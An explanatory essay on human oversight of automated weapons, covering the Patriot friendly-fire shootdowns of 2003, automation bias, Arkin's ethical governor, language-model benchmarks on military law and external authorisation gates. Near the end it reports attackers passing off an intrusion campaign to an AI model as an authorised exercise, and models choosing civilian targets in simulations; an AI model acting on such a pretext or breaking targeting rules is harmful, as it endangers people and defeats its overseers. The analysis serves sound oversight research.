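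In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the computer does. Under current Pentagon definitions, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised weapon, and Directive 3000.09 has special approval rules for defensive weapons of that kind.

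Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets also fly. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested its algorithms were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army therefore initially told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. In Hawley's view, the Army became complacent after the war. It relied more on automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience.

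In 2003, the rules for when Patriot could fire were set partly by orders and partly by software. Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The scope of that permission depended on what the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile. The programmed criteria covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, so Patriot could fire at more targets than narrower criteria would have allowed under the same orders.

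### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the second aircraft's crew as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 transponder before engine start and found it working, and Williams checked the switches at the proper times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Its best explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

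A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Without its own data link, the crew had limited information about other air traffic in the area. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly for the same reason.

As Main descended towards the base, his aircraft met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and at 2.48 a.m. their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard instantly.

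The inquiry thought that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the self-defence rules, the training, the battery's isolation, the faulty transponder, and flight routes that planners had drawn up without regard to the batteries' positions. Both the board and US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That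 explanation is narrower than the British one and does not address the criteria or the training. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before the system fired.

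Some Patriot crews had reason to doubt their screens before the invasion began. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, saw missile tracks appear when there were no missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, throwing open the door of the operations centre and yelling "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the news crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

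Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala in central Iraq in one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which marked the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was one of the missile's targets. The matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

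According to Riggs, who relies partly on unnamed sources, the second battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that looked more credible than any of the earlier false tracks, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. By pressing one more tab, the soldiers could have learned whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check. They killed White. The crew was euphoric when the screen showed, a few seconds after the launch, that the target had been destroyed.

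Hawley gives a different account of the order. He says the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", a step that commanders had added as a safeguard, and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it in the rush.

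Hawley also doubts that the system had misidentified an aircraft. In his account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track where there was no object, and the Patriot missile then flew to that spot, searched with its seeker for a ballistic missile, and found White's jet. Central Command said that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so it may be impossible to settle which account is correct.

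The accounts of blame also conflict. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but does not specify which ones. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

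Two episodes in which officers held fire deserve as much attention as the accident. Within the same hours, the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers had orders to launch but had more time. They checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen of the battery near Karbala showed fifteen missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. The officers had authority to shoot in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

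### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board, reviewing the whole campaign, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine threatening Iraqi missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success.

Patriot batteries made nine correct engagements and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their eleven engagements hit friendly forces. Relative to the 41,000 friendly flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as in the example of the ground robot's false alarms. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board added that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation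 much smaller still.

Those figures include only mistaken engagements that were carried out. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks, nearly all of which ended without a launch. Some tracks must have disappeared on their own, but people evidently prevented launches against others, as the battery to the south did. Human supervision of Patriot worked many times in 2003, though it failed twice.

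The board found three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. The board said this was no surprise after many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Second, air-defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with allied aircraft. The board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The published summary does not make clear what this would change for operators at the console. John Pike, who ran the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified material was "pretty vague".

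### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Michael Vane, the Army general in charge of air defence training at Fort Bliss, asked the Army's researchers about vigilance. He described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's group took on the study.

Hawley distinguishes between controlling a system and supervising it. A soldier who works through each engagement by hand knows what is in the sky because the job requires it. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment and more status displays to watch. People are bad at this because their attention fades when nothing happens, and they lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is around them and what it is about to do. When an alarm comes, they have to rebuild that understanding before they can judge whether the machine is right, which would take up much of the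 Patriot crew's minute. Other monitoring jobs also involve long periods without a threat. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that operators who search sonar images of the sea floor often get through entire datasets without encountering one.

Training is the usual remedy, but Hawley found that the Army had reduced it just as the job became harder. Supervisors need to know how the software produces its results and where it tends to fail. The Army instead drilled crews in fixed procedures and certified them once they could perform them. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require. He had warned of much of this in a 1992 paper, and after the war one of the Army's investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened.

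Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the Patriot crews did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, rejecting good advice, is called algorithm aversion. The paper gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

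The Patriot crews may not have suffered from automation bias in the strict sense, since their instructors had told them to trust the system, and they did. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher up the organisation. Teaching operators to be sceptical will therefore not help much if their doctrine still rewards firing quickly.

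A crew member with a veto needs enough time to use it and some evidence that does not come from the machine. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot crew had a minute but nothing to check the symbol on their screen against. In the F/A-18 case, the evidence was on another tab, but the Patriot crew ran out of time. The crew member with the veto must also know what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the tactical director apparently did not.

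Adding more people does not necessarily add independent evidence. Suppose each of three stations mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 100 cases. All three would be wrong together once in a million cases if their mistakes were unrelated, but about once in 100 if a single cause, such as shared software or the same interference, misled them all. The operators near Karbala treated agreement among three stations as strong confirmation, although the second and third may have added almost no evidence.

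Software can also narrow the choice in advance, as the ATLAS list of targets does. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, used a drone-monitoring screen that showed six possible responses to an emergency. In some versions, an AI greyed out the responses it classified as unavailable. Engineers have tried several ways of keeping supervisors effective, including different rules for when a machine hands a decision back.

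### The case for automatic fire

Hawley would keep the automatic mode. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on approving each interception will fall behind, and some missiles will get through. He regards this under-trust as the opposite of the Army's mistake in 2003. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* makes the more general point that relying on AI advice may save lives where the machine is better than people, and lead to deaths where people would have done better. How much a Patriot crew should rely on the machine depends on the target. Nobody can work through a ballistic missile interception by hand, but a crew usually has time to take another look at a slow object descending towards a friendly airfield.

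After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Batteries then needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before they can get it. Hawley says that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

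The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees now learn to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

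People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no Patriot battery is involved. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces downed three American F-15Es. All six aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026 and that the pilot ejected. To judge Patriot fairly, we would need to compare its errors with those of human crews facing the same traffic, which we cannot do with the figures from 2003.

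### Cadets and bad advice

Until recently, researchers had run few experiments on how military people respond to a machine's advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, that the researchers told them came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

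The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

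Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. That figure probably overstates how often people rejected the advice, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a person switched answers. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

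More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that testing was still going on (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets showed the kind of conditional trust that Hawley found missing in 2003. West Point's teaching may be the reason, though the cadets differed from the public in other ways, such as getting 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public.

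The task was also easier than a Patriot crew's work. Cadets saw the aircraft itself and gave an answer before receiving any advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw a symbol that already contained the computer's conclusion, and an ATLAS gunner starts from pictures that the software has selected. The cadets also did not have to watch empty screens for a day beforehand. Because every chance to reconsider came with a recommendation, the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking an enemy that the software never flagged.

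## Putting rules of engagement into software: Arkin's ethical governor

The Patriot crews of 2003 had to catch the computer's mistakes themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed giving that job to a second piece of software. Before a robot fired, the software would check whether the shot complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block it if it didn't. Arkin named the software the ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

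Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He told Communications of the ACM that it was "a hard sell" and that he had half expected the Army's planners to laugh at it. He published the design in a 2007 technical report and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His group also built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone, though the same logic could run on a ground robot.

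### From a proposed shot to a decision

Arkin keeps the robot's ordinary controller, which turns sensor readings into actions, and puts the governor between it and the weapon. When the controller proposes to fire, other software describes the scene in true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the commander allows attacks) or "the target is near a hospital". This software uses sensors, maps and reports from other units, and it rewrites the statements for every new proposal. Each identification has a degree of certainty, and somebody sets the minimum certainty before the mission.

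The governor compares these statements with a list of constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war or the ROE, while obligations come only from the ROE. One obligation in the prototype is "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The robot stores the legal constraints in long-term memory and the ROE for a particular mission in short-term memory.

Under Arkin's design, the robot may fire only if the law permits it and at least one obligation applies. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, he said he started by assuming that the robot may never fire by itself, then added obligations only for situations that existing technology can clearly recognise. A person writes each obligation and can be questioned about it afterwards.

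Using ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the firing condition is:

> fire only if *A* ∧ *N* ∧ *R* ∧ *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *P*

- *A*: a commander has authorised lethal force for the mission.
- *N*: attacking the target serves a military need.
- *R*: an operator has accepted responsibility.
- *D*: the software has identified the target with at least the required certainty.
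- *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on: a prohibition applies.
- *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on: an obligation applies.
- *P*: some available weapon and release point would keep the harm to civilians acceptable.

A single prohibition blocks the shot, no matter how many obligations support it. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies them as a non-combatant and the robot asks friendly forces to take them prisoner.

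To settle *P*, the prototype begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks every release point from which that weapon would work, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from the rest. It keeps the point with the least harm. If even that harm is too great for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

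A ground robot could use the same search to choose where to fire from. At the bridge, if the robot estimated the harm from each firing position before setting off, that estimate would count against the smooth lane behind the houses.

### A funeral and a convoy

One of the group's test scenarios recreates a real decision by US forces not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006. In the simulation, the drone detects enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and its controller proposes to attack them, as it does with every enemy it identifies.

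| Condition | What the software has | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: authority | Orders allowing attacks inside two kill zones | true |
| *N*: military need | A priority of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 | true |
| *R*: responsibility | The operator's acceptance before the mission | true |
| *D*: identification | "Muster of enemy soldiers", above the required certainty | true |
| *F*₁: target outside the kill zones | The group is inside one | false |
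| *F*₂: target near cultural property | The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark | **true** |
| *O*: obligation to attack | Musters are on the target list | not reached |
| *P*: acceptable harm | | not reached |

Because *F*₂ is true, the whole condition is false. The governor blocks the attack and reports the constraint responsible, and the drone continues its mission.

The governor matches the human decision here only because *F*₂ refers to a place. It takes no account of the funeral. If the same people had gathered in a field a kilometre away, *F*₂ would be false and the obligation to attack would apply. The decision would then depend on the harm estimate, which would depend on whether the software had counted the mourners as civilians or as part of the muster. The constraint also omits an exception in the law it comes from, the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, which allows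 a waiver when military necessity imperatively requires one.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The rules oblige the drone to attack convoys and no prohibition applies at first, so the software searches for a way to attack. It rejects a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, and eventually finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The rules for a priority-2 target tolerate low collateral damage, so the governor permits the drone to drop the bomb.

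The search stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. Once the software finds the bomb acceptable, it never compares it with the missile. It therefore minimises harm for the chosen weapon, but the legal duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapon. Programmers could fix this by making the software compare all the weapons first, but they would have to decide how much lower a chance of stopping the convoy to accept in order to protect the people in the taxi.

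### Signing for the mission

A person has to accept the governor's rules. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" that takes the operator through five steps before the robot can leave.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the system checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
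3. The screen shows each obligation to use force in plain language, with related news cases, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

The group tested the adviser with an experimenter playing an untrained user. For the funeral, it correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on enemy fighters and the prohibition near cultural property. For a case based on video of an Apache helicopter crew, whose pilot was told to kill a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the adviser displayed the right text, but the researchers were still running experiments on whether people who read it would follow the law more closely. Operators who have clicked through the same obligations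 many times may well stop reading them.

The operator can override the governor during the mission. The design combines the governor's setting and the override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses that setting, whatever it is.

| Governor permits fire | Operator overrides | Weapon can fire |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

One person can stop a shot without giving a reason, but forcing a shot that the governor has blocked takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. They must first read and tick off each constraint they are about to violate. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the idea of an emergency exception from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought an "imminent catastrophe" might justify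 breaking the laws of war. But they don't generally recommend forced shots, and suggest it may be wise to leave the option out.

The table is hazardous if engineers implement it literally. Suppose the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it to stop the weapon. If a bus then arrives and the governor withdraws permission, the table has "no" for permission and "yes" for override, so the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software had recorded that the operator meant to stop the shot. Separate controls for stopping a shot and forcing one would be safer.

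### Would a robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin hypothesized that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". Soldiers commit crimes out of anger or revenge, and they make mistakes when they are frightened or exhausted. A robot has no such emotions and does not tire. It also has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when a car approaches for unknown reasons. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should put civilian lives above its own survival, and that self-defence should never justify its killing civilians.

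That last argument supports sending a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine should choose the targets, because a remote operator can also let the car come closer. The advantage also shrinks when the robot is guarding soldiers, whom Arkin's design would allow it to defend, because the risk to their lives brings back the pressure to fire early. The argument from anger does apply to remote operators, who may have lost friends that week. But removing emotion would also remove mercy and the unease that makes people look again.

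Arkin's simulations can't show whether robots or soldiers behave better. His group assumed that the perception software would identify targets accurately, and tested what the governor did with those identifications. A comparison would need to put soldiers and robots in the same scenes, with the same poor view and the same time limit.

The project also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56% of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Two thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. The typical participant was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so other groups may well be more opposed.

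### Can software apply the rules?

The bridge company's card translates fairly easily into logic. Rule 4 becomes a prohibition that applies when the target is within 200 metres of the clinic and the company commander has not given permission. Rule 3 becomes a condition that the robot may fire at other people only if "hostile act or hostile intent" is true. But some other program has to judge whether the intent is hostile and pass the answer to the governor. The same applies to "combatant" and "surrendering". The engineers who train the perception software would then be interpreting the ROE, perhaps without realising it.

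Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* describes a drone commander named Sullivan watching four figures on a hill at two in the morning. Nobody had reported coalition soldiers there, everyone agreed the men were insurgents, and the crew began the ten-minute sequence for launching a missile. Sullivan then noticed that two of them were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never seen the Taliban do. Commanders on the ground checked with their units again, and the men turned out to be American soldiers.

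Arkin's design has some protection against such mistakes, because the governor takes in reports from other units and the robot can move to get a better look when certainty is too low. But the reports about the men on that hill were wrong, and a program with no category for soldiers exercising at night might have misidentified them with high certainty. The people involved nearly fired as well, though, and a constraint requiring a fresh check with ground units before every strike could have saved the four men even if no one had noticed the push-ups.

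The required certainty is also a moral choice. Suppose that attacking the wrong person is *k* times as bad as letting a lawful target go, and that *p* is the probability that the target is lawful. Firing is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*, which means

> *p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

A threshold of 95% therefore implies that a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as failing to attack a legitimate target, and 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad. Whoever sets the threshold makes that comparison, knowingly or not. The calculation also assumes that the software is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% certainty, which can easily be false when real targets are rare.

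Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit, such as a destroyed convoy and a dead taxi driver. The prototype replaces this comparison with a lookup table. A priority 1 target justifies no collateral damage, priority 2 justifies low damage, priorities 3 and 4 justify medium damage, and priority 5 justifies "high" damage, which has no upper limit. Under the law, some level of civilian harm is excessive for any target, so a real table would need a limit at the top. Arkin's group called its values purely hypothetical. Defenders of the approach can point out that human commanders lack a common unit too, and that lawyers can at least inspect a written table and object to its values before the system is used.

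The rules are often vague on purpose, to leave room for the soldier's judgement, and they can change during an operation. Arkin's design can handle changes between missions, since the adviser shows the operator new constraints before departure. Vagueness is harder to handle, but a robot need not have every power that a soldier has. A commander could leave rule 3 off the robot's list and let it attack only the Northern Brigade's vehicles, inside a marked area with no houses. This would remove most of the objection about hostile intent, but it would also make the robot somewhat less useful.

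Arkin's insistence on obligations creates another difficulty. Under the bridge card, soldiers *may* attack the Northern Brigade, and a gunner who understood the commander's purpose would wait to fire until the enemy vehicle had left the bridge. If a programmer turns "may" into "must", the robot fires at once and the wreck blocks the crossing. Making force obligatory keeps the robot from firing merely because it is permitted to, but it also removes the discretion to hold fire. Someone would have to write an exception for the bridge in advance or give the robot some representation of the commander's purpose.

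The governor would be most useful as a veto on shots that a person has already chosen. If it could only block shots, its errors would prevent some legitimate ones, but it would still enforce a geographical limit, such as the 200 metres around the clinic, when the gunner was tired. Gunners might still come to treat the absence of a veto as approval and check targets less carefully themselves. If the governor also replaces the gunner, the weapon can fire on a mislabelled target without a person checking it first.

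### Formal languages and language models

Arkin's prototype used simple logic with a small interpreter. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because many of the rules are explicit. Other researchers had used deontic logic, a branch of logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition.

Robots can also take orders in the form of formal policies. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, describe a system called KAoS, in which a person writes policies in a language designed for describing relationships between things, and software enforces them on the robots. In the survey's example of what can go wrong, a soldier tells the robots to watch "a shed in the back". The robots may not have mapped the yard yet, and even if they have, something must work out which shape on the map is the shed before they can apply a policy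 about it, even a formally perfect one.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to avoid this problem. They can work from the card as the lawyer wrote it, and they might even be able to interpret the push-ups. But Arkin had deliberately kept this kind of machine learning out of the governor. An operator can inspect explicit rules to see what the system will do and correct it, but nobody can read a language model's rules in the same way.

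Researchers have begun testing such models on military law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put questions based on the law of war, the ROE and the Pentagon's ethics regulation to 21 models. It found systematic failures and "substantial variation" in how well the models followed doctrine. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions. The leading closed models consistently beat the open models, which anyone can run, and the open models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was far stronger. This matters for a robot that may lose its radio link, because it has to carry its model on board.

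A model that can answer questions about the rules may still break them when it has something to gain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Newer models have superseded these three, so the rates are a poor guide to current performance. The simulations also concerned headquarters decisions, where a model has time to reason, whereas an armed robot would have to decide in seconds, from a camera image instead of a written description.

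### ASIMOV

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme develops benchmarks and builds no weapons or control software, according to *Wanted* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. In its call for proposals, DARPA argues that the field has lacked a benchmark that is "objectively measurable and independently verifiable". The agency loosely modelled the programme on a 1970s NASA scheme for testing space technology before launch, according to The New Republic.

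DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The recipients include the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Saab, and the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona State University (ExecutiveGov, 2024). They are to build generators that produce many variations of a scenario at increasing difficulty. An easy version of the bridge scenario might show a lone tank in an open field. A harder one would put the tank beside the clinic, and a still harder one would add a man climbing out of the tank with his hands half raised.

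The company CoVar plans to represent both the scenario and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts joined by labelled links, such as "tank – is near – clinic". Space Daily reports that CoVar wants to calculate a difficulty rating from each graph and calls the method a "mathematics of ethics". Testers could use such a graph to find which details change a system's behaviour. For example, they could move the clinic 300 metres away and check that this affects whether the robot fires, since no change would indicate a problem.

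Any such benchmark needs an answer key, but experienced officers and lawyers disagree on the hardest scenarios. Kitware (2024), which received $3.9 million, says that its benchmark will measure alignment with military values that include ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. If testers combine these into one number instead of scoring them separately, a robot that shoots a surrendering soldier could still get a high score by carrying out its orders well in the other scenarios.

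### Limits that hold while the weapon runs

A system that scores well before deployment can still exceed its authority in the field. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, proposes building the commander's limits into the weapon so that it must meet them each time it acts. He starts from a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers passed the operation off to an AI model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that a commander should not rely only on safeguards inside the model, because an enemy who can influence the model's inputs may also bypass those safeguards.

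He therefore wants the final check outside the AI system, preferably based in hardware that the AI can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would wait a fixed period for authorization and abort if none came. How much it could do alone would depend on what the action might harm. It could move or gather more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. Each proposed action would have one of four outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

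Oktenli's design, like Arkin's governor, checks a proposed action before the weapon can fire. Arkin's governor tests whether the shot is lawful and required, and the robot then normally fires unless somebody stops it. Oktenli's tests whether the machine has the authority to act, and it blocks the gravest actions unless a person approves them. His version is easier to build because it doesn't need access to the AI's internal workings and leaves the legal judgement to a person. It still relies on information such as whether the building beside the target is a clinic, so it shares the problem of unreliable inputs.

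Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which a check on each step would miss. His scheme only partly deals with this. A robot that took the lane behind the houses would make dozens of low-stakes movements. The gate would allow them all, and the operator would first learn of the route when the robot asked to fire.

Aborting by default protects civilians but reduces the robot's military effectiveness. If an enemy vehicle takes 15 seconds to cross the gap between two woods, and the operator needs 20 seconds to study the picture and approve the shot, the robot will never fire at it. An enemy could also prevent the robot from firing by jamming the radio. The Air Force accepted a similar loss of effectiveness when it restricted Patriot's authority to fire in 2003. A commander could relax the abort rule for a robot in an empty valley and keep it in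 the village, as long as the order to change the rule reaches the robot.

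## Giving a machine the commander's intent

A gunner can learn from a rule that a shot is allowed, but not whether it would help the mission. Officers use the commander's intent to judge that. If a vehicle could act on that intent too, it might cope with situations that no rule covers, including those that come up when it loses its link to its operator.

A US Army Research Laboratory report, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), sorts the orders a soldier might speak to a robot into seven types, roughly from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a plain command such as "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch", where the robot chooses only its path. The second type contains ambiguous references. To go "behind the parked car", the robot has to know which car the soldier means and from whose point of view "behind" is judged. The third type adds a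 condition such as "covertly".

From the fourth type on, the robot has to find its own tasks. If it is told to search an area for threats, it must determine what counts as a threat there and where to look. The fifth type requires it to detect that the situation has changed and switch to something more important, such as recovering a wounded soldier. In the sixth, it takes instructions from several people, who may contradict each other, and in the seventh, it works towards an end state with no regular human input. Holder thinks only the fourth type and above really test a robot's ability to interpret intent, because simpler orders leave it too little room to adapt.

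### How well officers do it

Human officers often misread their commander's intent. Holder recounts an experiment that Lawrence Shattuck published in 2000. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and their company commanders based their own orders on these. Each company commander then received two invented situation reports. In one, events had blocked the company's assigned task but left the battalion's larger aim within reach. In the other, the company had finished its task early and easily. The battalion commanders judged whether the company commanders' responses matched the intent in the original orders.

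The commanders accepted 17 of 32 responses, but six of those were poor matches. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay".

A machine could therefore do as well as a captain without being perfect. But captains tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a hundred vehicles running the same software could all misinterpret "delay" in the same way at the same time.

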